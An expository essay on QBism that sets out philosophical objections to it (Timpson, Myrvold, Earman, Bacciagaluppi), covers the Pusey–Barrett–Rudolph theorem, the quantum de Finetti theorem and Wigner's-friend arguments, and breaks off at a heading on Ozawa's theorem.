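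One can reject the first premise without being a QBist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Stairs argued in *A loose and separate certainty* (2012), a reply to Caves and colleagues, that a probability can be objective, even when it is 1, without anything in the system that guarantees the result. He drew on developments of Lewis's "best system" account of chance, in which the laws and chances are those in the summary of all events, past and future, that best combines simplicity and fit. A chance of 1 for Bob's result then reflects the overall pattern of events, and nothing in his particle needs to produce it. The locality argument therefore leaves room for objective certainty. *Quantum Knowledge, Quantum Belief, Quantum Reality* (2010), by a self-described "fellow traveler" of QBism, also defends objective probabilities for some quantum events and argues that they are compatible with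 a personalist account of belief.

Wayne Myrvold doubts that QBists gain much by saving locality. They save it partly by having each agent assign probabilities only to her own experiences, which never happen at a distance from her. *Subjectivists about Quantum Probabilities Should be Realists about Quantum States* (Myrvold 2019) compares this to declining to assess a colleague in order to avoid calling him incompetent, which shows everybody what one thinks of him. The restriction also seems too severe. A spy might send a last message in a quantum code and then take a cyanide pill, and an engineer might calculate half-lives to make a nuclear waste store safe for people not yet born. Both seem to be using quantum mechanics properly, though they won't experience the consequences. The comparison with the colleague is less convincing, because it assumes that Alice and Bob's distant results are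 common facts that QBists have chosen to leave out.

### Certain of something that is not certain

In *Quantum Bayesianism*, Timpson argues that QBists are committed to statements much like the philosopher G. E. Moore's example, "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Moore's sentence could be true, but nobody can sincerely assert it, because to assert that it is raining is to express the belief that it is. A QBist who assigns |0⟩ is certain that the 0/1 measurement will give 0, but she also holds that nothing in the world makes this result certain. So she must be willing to say, "I am certain that the result will be 0, but it is not certain that it will be 0."

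Timpson accepts White's distinction between a certain person and a certain thing, but it does not remove the oddity. A frenzied gambler may be certain that the ball will land on red although nothing about the wheel favours red. If he admitted this and remained just as certain, we would call him irrational. QBists accept the same combination of certainty and denial whenever they assign a pure state. Caves and colleagues ask what a hidden instruction in the particle could add for someone who is already certain. Timpson agrees that it would add nothing, but he thinks that expressly denying that one exists ought to weaken the certainty.

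Timpson considers two replies to the paradox. Perhaps "I am certain" is a statement made in the laboratory and "it is not certain" one made in philosophy, so that the two do not conflict. Or perhaps QBists can follow philosophers who think there are no moral facts but still say that stealing is wrong. Those philosophers can explain what moral talk is for, and QBists might similarly explain what certainty is for. Timpson still finds the paradox troubling, because he sees it as a symptom of a gap between reasons and beliefs. Good reasons to be certain that something will happen are usually reasons to think that it is certain to happen, and a QBist never has reasons of that kind. He also asks why collecting data should help anyone to cope with the world if the data never show which events the circumstances favour. One might answer that people who learn from data survive more often, but he replies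 that this is what needs explaining.

A QBist gains little by refusing to assign a probability of exactly 1 on the grounds that no real experimenter is that sure. She would still be almost certain of getting the outcome 0 while holding that nothing makes it even likely, which sounds hardly less strange. But the strangeness alone does not show that she is incoherent. Her bets are consistent with one another, and she can cite a long record of earlier results as her reason for making them. The disagreement is over whether such a record can be a good reason if it is not evidence of anything that makes the results come out as they do.

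### Why sodium conducts electricity

Timpson's other objection concerns explanation. Physicists use quantum mechanics to explain why some solids conduct electricity and others do not, even when they contain similar densities of electrons. The regular arrangement of ions in a crystal restricts the electrons to bands of energy separated by gaps. The electrons fill the states from the lowest energy up. If the highest filled states lie in the middle of a band, a small voltage can move electrons into empty states just above, and the material conducts. If the filled states stop at the edge of a gap, the material is an insulator, or a semiconductor if the gap is small.

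The explanation of why sodium conducts is about the states that electrons in the solid can occupy, and a QBist does not think there are facts about those states. She can explain why someone with certain beliefs about sodium's structure would expect it to conduct, but Timpson says that we want to know "why in fact it does so". He avoids examples such as radioactive half-lives, in which the thing to be explained is itself a probability, because they would beg the question against QBists.

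He also looks for an account of reality that would suit them. The best he can offer is a world of systems with powers to produce events, where no law, not even a statistical one, governs how the powers act at the smallest scale. On this account, sodium conducts because its parts have the power to make it conduct. The philosopher Carl Hoefer had made a similar complaint about hydrogen. He argued that saying protons and electrons have a capacity to form stable atoms explains almost nothing, whereas the Schrödinger equation shows in detail how and why such atoms form.

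Fuchs and Schack have replied that explanations in quantum mechanics are like explanations in probability theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia comments that this still leaves QBists unable to appeal to objective states of the electrons. It suggests that they could accept the loss and point out that believers in such states have long had trouble with measurement and nonlocality. They could also treat explanation itself as personal, a matter of bringing an agent's beliefs into an economical whole. Timpson mentions the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's view that to explain a phenomenon is to provide a model that fits it into a theory. On this view, a QBist could use the band model to explain a phenomenon without believing that the model describes the electrons.

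None of these replies is developed enough to settle the matter. Caves and colleagues' answer about the unbroken run of 0s does not help either. They used entangled particles to argue that nobody should look for hidden instructions behind individual results. But the band explanation does not use hidden instructions, so their argument seems to give no reason to reject it.

### The Pusey–Barrett–Rudolph theorem

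Even if something about the system guarantees each certain result, it does not follow that each pure state is a separate fact about the system. One physical condition of a particle might guarantee both the result 0 in the 0/1 measurement and the result + in the +/− measurement. Preparing |0⟩ would sometimes leave the particle in that condition, and so would preparing |+⟩. Similarly, the ace of hearts fits both "a red card" and "an ace". On this view, |0⟩ and |+⟩ would be incomplete information about the particle's real condition.

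In 2012 Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph proved that, on certain assumptions, this cannot be so. Suppose that two sources each prepare either |0⟩ or |+⟩, and that one time in ten, whichever state it prepares, a source leaves its particle in a condition that fits both. If the sources are independent, both particles will be in such conditions one time in a hundred. Nothing about that pair then reveals which of the four possible preparations produced it. Now an experimenter makes a joint measurement on the pair with four possible results, each of which the Born rule forbids for one of the preparations:

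| Result of the joint measurement | Preparation that never gives it |
|---|---|
| (\|0⟩\|1⟩ + \|1⟩\|0⟩)/√2 | \|0⟩\|0⟩ |
| (\|0⟩\|−⟩ + \|1⟩\|+⟩)/√2 | \|0⟩\|+⟩ |
| (\|+⟩\|1⟩ + \|−⟩\|0⟩)/√2 | \|+⟩\|0⟩ |
| (\|+⟩\|−⟩ + \|−⟩\|+⟩)/√2 | \|+⟩\|+⟩ |

The measurement must give one of the four results, and quantum mechanics forbids each result for one of the preparations. Yet that preparation could have left the pair in exactly this condition, so it would sometimes lead to the forbidden result. To avoid the contradiction, |0⟩ and |+⟩ must never produce the same condition. For states that are closer together, the proof uses more particles.

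The theorem assumes that the quantum predictions are correct and makes two further assumptions. The first is that each particle has a physical condition, which need not be a quantum state, and that a preparation affects later results only through that condition. The second is that particles from separate sources have independent conditions. QBists reject the first assumption because they do not think that any condition of the particle fixes its results or even their probabilities. The theorem counts against people who treat quantum states as partial knowledge of a hidden reality. Friederich, whose account has no such hidden reality, leaves the theorem aside for the same reason.

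### Myrvold's challenge

Myrvold thinks that QBists cannot dismiss the theorem so easily. He accepts for the sake of argument that every probability is personal, and asks what an agent should then believe about the world. In his first example, Alice types a line of either Lewis Carroll or Shakespeare into a laptop and expects to see tomorrow which one she typed. She must therefore believe that the two lines put the laptop into different internal states, however little she knows about how it works.

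To make this precise, let cr stand for Alice's degree of belief, or credence. She considers a theory T about the possible physical conditions ω of a system. If there are finitely many conditions, her credence in a result r after an act a should satisfy

cr(r|a, T) = Σ cr(ω|a, T) × cr(r|ω, T)

where the sum runs over the conditions. The act does not appear in the last factor, because Alice believes that it affects the result only by changing the condition of the system. Suppose she thinks that some condition could follow from either of two acts. At least one result must be possible in that condition, so she must regard this result as possible after either act. It follows that if she believes a measurement can distinguish the acts perfectly, she must also believe that they never produce the same condition.

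A physicist who can prepare |0⟩ or |1⟩ believes that the 0/1 measurement distinguishes the two preparations perfectly, so she should believe that they leave the particle in physically different conditions. Myrvold extends this conclusion to states such as |0⟩ and |+⟩ by rewriting the Pusey–Barrett–Rudolph proof in terms of Alice's credences. He weakens the assumption of independence, because quantum mechanics gives some reason to doubt that particles ever have wholly separate conditions. In his version, somebody rolls separate dice to choose the two preparations and then tells Alice the complete physical condition of the pair. If she then learns how one particle was prepared, she should learn nothing more about how the other was prepared. Her confidence that distinct pure states correspond to distinct physical conditions must be at least as great as her total confidence in theories that meet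 the requirements. She can rule out that correspondence only if she gives every such theory zero credence.

Myrvold takes care not to contradict QBism's stated principles. He does not assume that results exist before measurements, or that Alice's certainty guarantees anything, since the laptop may be broken. He therefore sees only two ways for a QBist to resist. The QBist can say that her acts affect her later experiences without changing anything in between, or she can reject talk of causes here altogether. Schack takes the second option in a reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes. He says that no laws determine objective probabilities for measurement results, and that "the world does not evolve according to a mechanism".

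Myrvold doubts that anyone really believes in a world without even statistical laws, since people pay more for a laptop with more memory. He also asks what evidence there could be for such a world. He thinks quantum experiments cannot supply any, because they reveal regular, law-like connections between preparations and results. This challenge is fair, because the Kochen-Specker theorem and Bell's theorem count against answers that exist before the measurement, but not against stable probabilities. Fuchs has said that accepting QBism involves temperament and something like a leap of faith. If that is the whole case, Myrvold is content to agree that QBists have given no reason to believe in a world without statistical laws.

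Still, his conclusion is weaker than the claim that there is one correct state. The factor cr(r|ω, T) is Alice's credence, and Bob's may differ. Suppose they agree that a device with two settings leaves particles in a different physical condition on each setting. Alice could be certain that the first condition leads to 0, and Bob that it leads to 1. Both would believe that |0⟩ and |1⟩ correspond to different conditions of the particle, as Myrvold says they should, but they would match the states to the conditions in opposite ways. Showing that one of them is wrong requires the further assumption that a particle's condition fixes the probabilities of its results, independently of what anyone believes. Myrvold thinks experimenters can test a theory of this kind by repeating a preparation many times and checking whether the frequencies of the results approach the values it predicts.

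## Can repeated measurements show that a state assignment is wrong?

Laboratories repeat preparations many times as a matter of routine. A physicist who has built a source of atoms and wants to know which state it produces can measure a few thousand of them and calculate the state from the frequencies. This is quantum state tomography. Suppose she makes the 0/1 measurement on 1,000 atoms and gets 0 on 900 of them. She makes the +/− measurement on another 1,000 and the measurement along the remaining axis on 1,000 more, and in both batches the two results come up 500 times each. She estimates an expectation of 0.8 for z and 0 for x and y, which gives

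ρ = ½(I + 0.8σz) = 0.9|0⟩⟨0| + 0.1|1⟩⟨1|

Physicists usually say that tomography reveals an unknown state ρ that the source prepared repeatedly. This seems to be a problem for QBism, because a state that nobody knows cannot be anybody's belief. Fuchs recalls that people have often cited tomography as proof that quantum states are objective.

Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2001) argue in *Unknown Quantum States* that the phrase "unknown quantum state" contradicts itself if states are somebody's knowledge, because at least the person who assigns a state must know it. Anyone who uses the phrase must therefore either name another agent whose state it is or describe the procedure without it. In tomography there is no other agent, unless one imagines a "man in the box" who sits inside the source and knows what it prepares. Caves, Fuchs and Schack therefore set out to describe tomography without the phrase.

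### An unknown state as a manner of speaking

De Finetti had faced the same difficulty with coins. In his view, a bent coin has no true probability of heads, although a statistician may speak of one as unknown. He replaced the unknown probability with a judgment that the tosses are exchangeable. An agent makes this judgment if the order of the tosses does not affect her probabilities and she could add any number of tosses without changing this. De Finetti proved that her probabilities then match those of someone who believes that the coin has a fixed probability of heads and is unsure of its value.

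The quantum de Finetti theorem does the same for states. Let ρ^(N) be the state an agent assigns to N particles from a source. If she judges the particles exchangeable, then for every N

ρ^(N) = ∫ P(ρ) ρ^⊗N dρ

Here ρ^⊗N stands for N independent particles, each in state ρ, and P(ρ) distributes a total weight of 1 over the possible states. The agent can therefore talk as if a man in the box were preparing the same state each time and P(ρ) were her uncertainty about which one. But she has assumed only that the particles are interchangeable for prediction.

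The requirement that she could add more particles is essential. Three qubits in the state (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2 look the same in any order, but their state cannot be written in the form above. Schack, Brun and Caves point out in *Quantum Bayes rule* that no four-particle state with the same symmetry contains these three qubits as a part.

Each exchangeable assignment also has only one P(ρ), which is surprising because a density operator usually has many mixtures that yield it. An equal mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩ is the same state of one qubit as an equal mixture of |+⟩ and |−⟩. But the two mixtures give different predictions for two qubits from the same source. The results of 0/1 measurements on the qubits always match if both are in |0⟩ or both are in |1⟩, but match only half the time if both are in |+⟩ or both are in |−⟩.

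The theorem also depends on quantum mechanics using complex numbers. Caves, Fuchs and Schack show that it fails in a version of the theory that uses only real numbers, so coherence alone does not justify speaking of an unknown state.

Someone who believes that every particle has a correct state can accept all of this and read P(ρ) as uncertainty about a real ρ. The theorem shows that physicists can do tomography without assuming a correct state, but it doesn't rule one out.

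### How Alice and Bob come to agree

When an agent learns the results D of measurements on some of the particles, she can update the weights for the rest:

P(ρ|D) = P(D|ρ) × P(ρ) / P(D)

This has the form of Bayes's rule and applies to the particles she has not yet measured. *The Status of the Bayes Rule in QBism* (2022) describes the change she makes to the state of a measured particle as analogous to Bayes's rule but not an instance of it.

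Suppose Alice and Bob judge that the particles from a source are exchangeable and consider only two states possible. One is the state from the opening example, which gives 0 with probability 0.9, and the other is its mirror image, which gives 0 with probability 0.1. Alice starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the first state, and Bob starts with odds of 9 to 1 against it. They make the 0/1 measurement on ten particles and get eight 0s and two 1s.

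Every 0 is nine times as probable under the first state as under the second, so each 0 multiplies the odds by 9, while each 1 divides them by 9. Eight 0s and two 1s therefore multiply the odds by 9⁸/9² = 9⁶ = 531,441.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Odds on the first state before the trials | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Probability of 0 on the first particle | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Odds on the first state after ten trials | 4,782,969 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 |
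| Probability of 0 on the next particle | 0.9000 | 0.9000 |

Alice and Bob began with opposite expectations, but after ten particles their probabilities for the next result differ by about one part in 100,000. Neither had to consult a correct state to reach this near-agreement. Caves, Fuchs and Schack hold that the whole purpose of tomography is to bring observers to agree about future predictions, not to uncover a state of nature.

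But Alice and Bob have come to agree on 0.9, and the observed frequency was 0.8. If the frequency stayed at 0.8 for 1,000 particles, both would become overwhelmingly confident in the first state, even though 800 zeros in 1,000 trials is more than ten standard deviations below the 900 expected under that state. Bayes's rule compares only the states on their list, and 0.9 is closer to 0.8 than 0.1 is. Someone who began with equal weight on every probability from 0 to 1 would end at about 0.80. General convergence therefore requires an agent to give some weight, however small, to the states around the one that best fits the data.

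The measurements must also be informative enough. If Alice and Bob make only 0/1 measurements, the data fix ⟨z⟩, but their estimates of ⟨x⟩ and ⟨y⟩ still depend on their priors. If ⟨z⟩ settles at 0.8 and Alice's prior favours no direction in space, she gives + a probability of ½ on the next particle. Schack, Brun and Caves warn that she should not then predict that about half of many future +/− measurements will give +. The squares of the expectations cannot add up to more than 1, so ⟨x⟩ could lie anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6, and the frequency of + anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

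For the two agents to reach the same state, the factor P(D|ρ) must also be the same for both, so they have to agree on what their device measures. Suppose a detector's light comes on in every trial. Alice believes that the light means 0, while Bob believes that the wires are crossed and it means 1. Even if both are open-minded about the source and judge the particles exchangeable, no amount of data from this detector will make their state assignments converge. Alice's will approach |0⟩ and Bob's will approach |1⟩, though both agents will correctly predict that the light comes on again.

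They could test the detector on particles whose state they already agree about, but then they would be relying on a shared judgment about the source of those particles. Physicists also speak of the "unknown" operation that a device performs. *Unknown Quantum States and Operations, a Bayesian View* (Fuchs and Schack, 2004) treats that phrase in the same way, using a second de Finetti theorem that also starts from a judgment about which trials are interchangeable.

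### Priors that the data do not wash out

Fuchs and Schack give an example to show that data alone never determine a probability. Somebody throws a die ten times and never gets a 6. Someone sure that the die is fair will say that the probability of a 6 on the next throw is 1/6. Someone with no opinion about the die can use a rule that goes back to Laplace, which adds one imaginary throw for each face and gives 1/16. A third person knows that the die came from a box with two kinds of trick dice, one that never shows 1 and one that never shows 6. The ten throws included a 1, so that person says 0.

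The person who is sure that the die is fair would say 1/6 after any number of throws, because she treats them as independent trials with a fixed probability. The quantum equivalent is to assign the same ρ to every particle independently, so that P(ρ) has all its weight on one state and updating by Bayes's rule leaves it unchanged. Schack, Brun and Caves observe that this can happen to someone who is trying to assume as little as possible. If she assigns N qubits the state with the greatest uncertainty, she gives equal probability to every possible series of results. After a thousand 0s in a row, her probability for another 0 is still ½, because the series ending in 0 and the one ending in 1 were equally probable from the start.

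Most practising physicists rarely notice how much their conclusions depend on the prior. *Are Non-Boolean Event Structures the Precedence or Consequence of Quantum Probability?* (2019) attributes this to their usually having so much data that they can get by with almost any poorly thought-out idea of probability. But even unlimited data do not always make the prior irrelevant. *Priors in quantum Bayesian inference* (Fuchs and Schack, 2009) considers an endless series of 0/1 measurements that all give 0, and works out what state three agents with different priors would assign to the next particle.

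One agent judges the particles exchangeable and spreads her weight evenly over all pure states. As the 0s accumulate, her state assignment approaches |0⟩. Another has a random number generator from a company he trusts. He assigns |+⟩ to each particle independently and never changes that assignment. Fuchs and Schack name his prior after Rosencrantz and Guildenstern, who watch a coin come up heads again and again in Tom Stoppard's play. A third agent expects the source to produce a run of one result and then switch permanently to the other. She gives a switch after k particles a weight proportional to 2^(−k²), so she considers long runs extremely unlikely. After a single 0, her probability that the next result will be 1 is about 0.89. After three 0s it is above 0.99, and after ten her odds on a 1 are about two million to one. Each new 0 contradicts her prediction, yet makes her more certain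 that the next result will be 1. In the limit she assigns |1⟩, which is orthogonal to the first agent's |0⟩.

This "counter-inductive" agent is coherent at every step. She isn't realistic, but Fuchs and Schack describe a disagreement that could easily occur in a laboratory. One agent judges all the qubits from a source exchangeable, and another judges only successive pairs exchangeable. At the start they agree about each individual qubit. Suppose the data then look as if each pair were in the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. The second agent approaches that state, while the first approaches an equal mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩ for each qubit separately. When the first qubit of the next pair gives 0, the second agent is certain that its partner will too, and the first agent gives this a probability of ½. The first agent can see in her notebook that the results have matched in every pair, but she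 has committed herself to ignoring this pattern by judging the order of the qubits irrelevant.

QBists can criticize such agents without calling their states incorrect. The *QBism Picture Book* explains that any criticism must be based on the agent's own wider beliefs. The owner of the random number generator presumably believes that machines break down and that companies cut corners. Had he taken those beliefs into account, he would not have treated the trials as strictly independent. This is sensible advice, but someone who had no such beliefs would have no reason to follow it.

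### After a result she held impossible

Alice assigns |0⟩ to a particle, makes the 0/1 measurement and gets 1. She can't update with Bayes's rule, because she would have to divide by the probability she gave this result, which was zero. The rule for updating quantum states, ρ_d = 𝒜_d(ρ)/p_d, fails too, because both 𝒜_d(ρ) and p_d are zero. Unlike the agents with stubborn priors, she has no rule she can apply.

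The philosopher John Earman, in *The Relation between Credence and Chance*, treats this as an unsolved problem for anyone who updates personal probabilities. Philosophers have proposed remedies for ordinary probability, such as taking conditional probabilities as basic, so that they exist even when the condition has probability zero, or replacing zero with an infinitely small number. Earman says it is not yet clear whether such remedies extend to quantum mechanics.

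QBists are less troubled by the gap because they do not think an agent must always update by Bayes's rule. According to *QBians Do Not Exist* (2020), a reply to Earman, she need not even expect to. Coherence governs the prices she sets at one time. When her beliefs break down, she has to construct a new state from her experience and expectations.

Alice may decide that the detector misfired and keep |0⟩ for the next particle from the same source. She may decide that the source has drifted and assign a mixture. Or she may conclude that she should never have been so sure. Nothing in QBism ranks these options. She must accept that the result was 1, but she can still assign probability zero to a 1 for the next particle and be coherent. So the requirement that she revise is rather weak, and any stronger requirement has to come from her other beliefs.

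When an agent gives an outcome a probability strictly between 0 and 1, results can clearly discredit her state without showing that it was wrong. This distinction is harder to maintain for Alice, who assigned |0⟩ and then got a 1, because her state excluded that result. Fuchs holds that neither Alice nor an agent whose state allowed the 1 is right or wrong, based on his claim that nothing in the world settled the result in advance. Even so, one can say that the result discredited Alice's state without saying that she missed a correct one. A 1 rules out |0⟩ as a guide to that measurement, but it does not choose among |1⟩, |+⟩ and every mixture that allowed a 1. QBists can therefore concede that the result discredited |0⟩ and still claim that no quantum state is the correct one. Believers in objective chance will say that the chance of a 1 was not zero, so Alice must revise her state because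 it was wrong, whereas a QBist will say that she revises it to do better on the next bet.

Alice could have avoided the problem by giving a weight of one in a thousand to the possibility that the source produces an equal mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩. A single result of 1 would then have moved all her weight to that possibility. But with that weight, she would not have been assigning the pure state |0⟩ to the particle.

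### The judgment behind the agreement

Alice and Bob's agreement depends entirely on their judging the particles exchangeable, which raises the question of whether that judgment is ever correct. In *A Critic Looks at QBism*, the philosopher Guido Bacciagaluppi (2013) considers the objection that convergence must be a sign that agents are tracking something "out there". He replies on de Finetti's behalf that exchangeability is a feature of an agent's priors, entirely independent of how the system behaves, and that with a finite number of trials any agreement only reflects past performance.

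If, as this defence holds, nothing about the source makes a judgment of exchangeability correct, QBists cannot say that the physicist who adopts it has judged the source correctly and the counter-inductive agent has not. They can say that the physicist's judgment is simpler and has served people better so far. A critic will ask why it has served them better, and will suggest that this is because the source is stable.

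Bacciagaluppi offers QBists a basis for such judgments. The coin's weight distribution is an objective property, not a probability, and an agent may use it to set her odds, although nothing compels her to. He suggests treating a quantum system's Hamiltonian, the operator that represents its energy and governs how it evolves, in the same way. Even the ground state could be an objective condition of definite energy, with probabilities entering only when an agent uses it to assign them. Fuchs regards Hamiltonians as personal, so he cannot accept this without giving up part of his view.

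Bacciagaluppi also worries that QBists assume too much when they write the probability of a result as a function of its operator alone. Very different procedures can share the same operators. For example, two Stern–Gerlach magnets placed one after the other at right angles have the same operators as a suitable single interaction with a second system. Bacciagaluppi finds that QBists don't explain why an agent should give the results of both procedures the same probabilities, and so pool their data. A QBist could reply that the operators only summarize her expectations, so assigning two procedures the same operators already means giving their results the same probabilities. This reply makes the pooling consistent but doesn't explain why it works.

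Earman uses repeated measurements to argue for objective probabilities. Suppose an experimenter repeatedly prepares a system in the same pure state and makes the same yes/no measurement. Quantum mechanics treats the trials as independent, each with the same probability of yes, so by the law of large numbers the frequency of yes will almost surely approach that probability. In real experiments it quickly appears to do so. An inductive sceptic may object that the trend could end tomorrow, but Earman replies that such scepticism, if pushed too far, would undermine all of science. He finds it "hard to resist" the idea that these probabilities reflect objective features of the world.

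Earman adds a theorem about an agent who learns that a yes/no measurement for |0⟩ has given yes. If she gave yes any probability above zero and updates by the textbook rule, she will assign |0⟩, whatever state she assigned before. Alice and Bob can therefore start with very different states and agree after one result. In Earman's view, the measurement has prepared |0⟩, so the objective chances are now those of |0⟩ and both agents' beliefs automatically match them.

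*QBians Do Not Exist* replies that the agent has already made two judgments before Earman's theorem applies. She has decided that her experience corresponds to the operator |0⟩⟨0|, and that the textbook rule suits this device, although quantum mechanics allows other rules for the same operator. Since nothing objective ties a raw experience to an operator, no objective state follows from the experience. This repeats the argument about preparation devices, and the theorem gives no independent reason to reject it.

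QBists answer the argument from frequencies by distinguishing frequencies, which are facts, from probabilities, which are an agent's beliefs. It is a fact that ten trials gave eight 0s, but Bob's belief that the next result has a probability of 0.9 depends on both those results and his prior. Fuchs and Schack wrote in 2004 that measurement results, unlike quantum states, represent physical facts, and that deriving a probability from data alone is cheating because it uses a prior without admitting it. Earman's argument also faces the objection from Fuchs's imaginary dialogue, because "almost surely" only means "with probability 1".

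The distinction is sound, but defenders of chance such as Lewis accept it too. They invoke chances to explain why the frequencies are so regular. QBists can show in reply that agents who learn from data do not need chances in order to agree, but they cannot give a reason, beyond past success, to prefer the judgments that lead to agreement.

QBists have since narrowed their reply. *Quantum probabilities as Bayesian probabilities*, by Caves, Fuchs and Schack, described two scientists who collect data together and reach the same state. Stacey rejects the idea that they collect data together because, as he also argues against their 2007 paper, results are personal to the agent who gets them. He applies the theorem only to one agent's beliefs. Alice supposes that tomorrow she will adopt one of two exchangeable assignments. If the two have at least a little in common, she can expect now that the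 choice between them will eventually stop mattering to her. This version does not involve Bob, and it treats the eight 0s as a fact for Alice.

This strengthens Bacciagaluppi's own objection. He argues that the agreement between agents that de Finetti's theorem is supposed to deliver requires that they can inspect and pool each other's data. If Bob's notebook only gives Alice a further experience of her own, she can still use the calculation with 9⁶ to work out what to expect from the source. But to conclude that she and Bob will agree, she must also take his report to be a record of what he found.

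## Do two observers share the result of a measurement?

Whether Alice can take Bob's report as a record of what he found matters even more when they assign orthogonal states. Suppose Alice assigns |0⟩ to a particle, Bob assigns |1⟩, and somebody makes the 0/1 measurement. If the result is a single event that both of them learn about, a 0 would give them both reason to reject Bob's state, though it would not make |0⟩ the correct state.

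QBists deny that two observers share a single result, because they regard a result as one agent's experience. Schack (2023), in *When will two agents agree on a quantum measurement outcome?*, accepts that two people who measure the same system therefore need not see the same result. QBists read quantum mechanics as allowing Alice to get 0 and Bob to get 1, in which case each of them wins the bet. The main reason for this surprising view is a thought experiment that Eugene Wigner published in 1961.

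### Wigner and his friend

In her sealed laboratory, Wigner's friend makes the 0/1 measurement on a particle in state |+⟩, gets a result, say 0, and assigns |0⟩. Wigner, outside, treats the laboratory as one isolated system and, before he has asked her anything, assigns

|Φ⟩ = (|0⟩|F₀⟩ + |1⟩|F₁⟩)/√2

where |F₀⟩ is his state for a friend who will answer "0" if he asks what she saw, and |F₁⟩ is his state for one who will answer "1".

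Wigner's state |Φ⟩ differs from the one he would assign if he knew that his friend had a result but not which one. That state would be an equal mixture of |0⟩|F₀⟩ and |1⟩|F₁⟩. Both states give probability ½ to each answer if Wigner asks her, but they give different predictions for a kind of measurement that the physicist David Deutsch was the first to consider. It is a yes/no measurement on the friend and the particle together, in which |Φ⟩⟨Φ| is the operator for yes. Wigner is certain of yes, but the probability of yes is only ½ under |0⟩|F₀⟩, |1⟩|F₁⟩ or any mixture of the two.

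If it is a fact for everyone that the friend got 0, then anybody who knew this and applied the textbook rule would assign |0⟩|F₀⟩, and Wigner would be certain of yes because he had left out something that had already happened. If |Φ⟩ is the correct state instead, the friend's result is not yet settled, and she is wrong to think that she has one. Either way, only one of the two has the correct state. Both can be right only if the friend's result is a hidden variable, a fact in addition to the quantum state, like the particle positions in pilot-wave theory, and QBists reject hidden variables.

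Wigner sided with the friend. He thought it absurd to say that a conscious person had been in "suspended animation" until he spoke to her, and he concluded that the usual equations of quantum mechanics must fail for conscious observers.

DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack (2020), in *Respecting One's Fellow*, keep both assignments. Since |Φ⟩ expresses only Wigner's expectations, he can assign it and still believe that his friend has had the experience of seeing 0 or of seeing 1. Assigning it commits him only to the view that it matters whether he questions her first. If he does, his probability for yes afterwards is ½. If he doesn't, the question he would have asked her has no answer for him, and his probability for yes is 1. They compare this with the double-slit experiment, where the chance that a particle lands at a given spot depends on whether anyone checks which slit it went through.

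This solution works only if the friend's 0 is not already a result for Wigner. If it were, he would have to account for it whether or not he had asked her. QBists therefore made results personal for consistency, not because of any experiment. The phrase "facts for the agent" goes back to the 2007 paper by Caves, Fuchs and Schack, and Fuchs explained the connection with Wigner's friend in 2010.

### Two agents on an equal footing

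The physicists Veronika Baumann and Časlav Brukner asked what the friend should expect from the yes/no measurement. It seems that she should use |0⟩|F₀⟩ if she got 0 and |1⟩|F₁⟩ if she got 1, and both states give yes a probability of ½. She can therefore tell Wigner her prediction without revealing her result or disturbing the experiment. Yet he is certain of yes. To avoid the objection that his result is his alone, Baumann and Brukner have him write it on a piece of paper, which she can later read.

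DeBrota and colleagues answer that the friend has broken the QBist rule that no agent assigns a state to herself. The state |F₀⟩ would commit her to a probability of 1 that she will answer "0" when asked. But she decides what to answer, and she may say "1" or do something else. It makes no sense for her to bet on her own free choice as she would bet on a particle. Like Wigner, she should treat everything outside her own agency as a physical system on which she acts. That system includes Wigner, the particle, the paper and the laboratory around her. DeBrota and colleagues call this a quantum Copernican principle. When two agents act on each other, each is a physical system for the other, and neither has a privileged view.

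DeBrota and colleagues say that the story does not determine what probability she should then give to finding "yes" on the paper, because that depends on the states and operations she has assigned to Wigner and the rest. This removes the contradiction by leaving her prediction open. But she can learn from earlier runs, and if she had found "yes" every time, she would presumably come to expect it, whatever she had seen in the laboratory.

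QBists give a similar reply to Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner, who derived a contradiction from a more elaborate thought experiment with two agents inside laboratories and two outside. The derivation assumes that if one agent is certain that another, who reasons with the same theory, is certain of something, then the first agent may be certain of it too. QBists reject this as a general rule. An agent can ask others for their probabilities and treat the answers as data. Scientists who work as one team also share their probabilities, but people who perform measurements on one another cannot form such a team. QBists also have reason to reject the rule because they allow Alice to be certain of 0 while Bob is certain of 1. If Alice learned of Bob's certainty, the rule would make her certain of both.

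Later versions of the thought experiment lead to a stronger result. *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (Zwirn, 2026) gives a simplified form of a theorem that Bong and colleagues published in 2020. Charlie and Debbie, in separate laboratories, share two qubits in the state (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩)/√3, and each makes a 0/1 measurement. Outside, Alice can either ask Charlie for his result or undo his measurement and make the +/− measurement on his particle, and Bob has the same choice with Debbie. According to quantum mechanics, Charlie and Debbie never both get 1, Bob never gets − if Charlie got 0, and Alice never gets − if Debbie got 0. Yet if Alice and Bob both undo the measurements and make their own, both get − one time in twelve. When that happens, Alice's − means that Debbie got 1, so Charlie got 0, so Bob cannot have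 got −. The contradiction depends on four assumptions: quantum mechanics applies to observers, an outsider can in principle undo an observer's measurement, a free choice of measurement has no connection with events outside its future, and a result that anyone has seen is a fact for everybody. QBists give up the last assumption.

*On the objectivity of measurement outcomes* (2021) objects that proofs of this kind rest on a mistaken assumption about how the friends' results correlate with those of the people outside, which would affect steps such as the one from Charlie's 0 to Bob's result. Healey (2018), in *Quantum Theory and the Limits of Objectivity*, examined three such arguments. He found two weakened by their reliance on the results of measurements that nobody made, but he accepted the third. He concluded that this one should make us reconsider the objectivity of results, even if every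 careful measurement we ever make has a definite result. This concession is notable because Healey's own account of correct states appeals to the statistics of objective events.

Nobody can undo a measurement that a person has made, and perhaps nobody ever will. The theorem therefore gives no reason to suspect that colleagues in an ordinary laboratory see different things. It shows that universal quantum mechanics and shared results cannot both hold unless one gives up locality or the possibility of undoing a measurement. A physicist who thinks that quantum mechanics breaks down for observers, as Wigner did, can keep shared results.

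In *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics*, DeBrota and List (2026) distinguish the view that there are no facts about results at all from three milder views: that results are facts only relative to an observer, that the facts don't fit together into one coherent whole, and that reality consists of several subjective worlds. They think the main thrust of QBism is not to deny that there are facts about results. This fits with the fact that DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack are willing to grant that Wigner's friend really has seen something.

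### Ozawa's theorem

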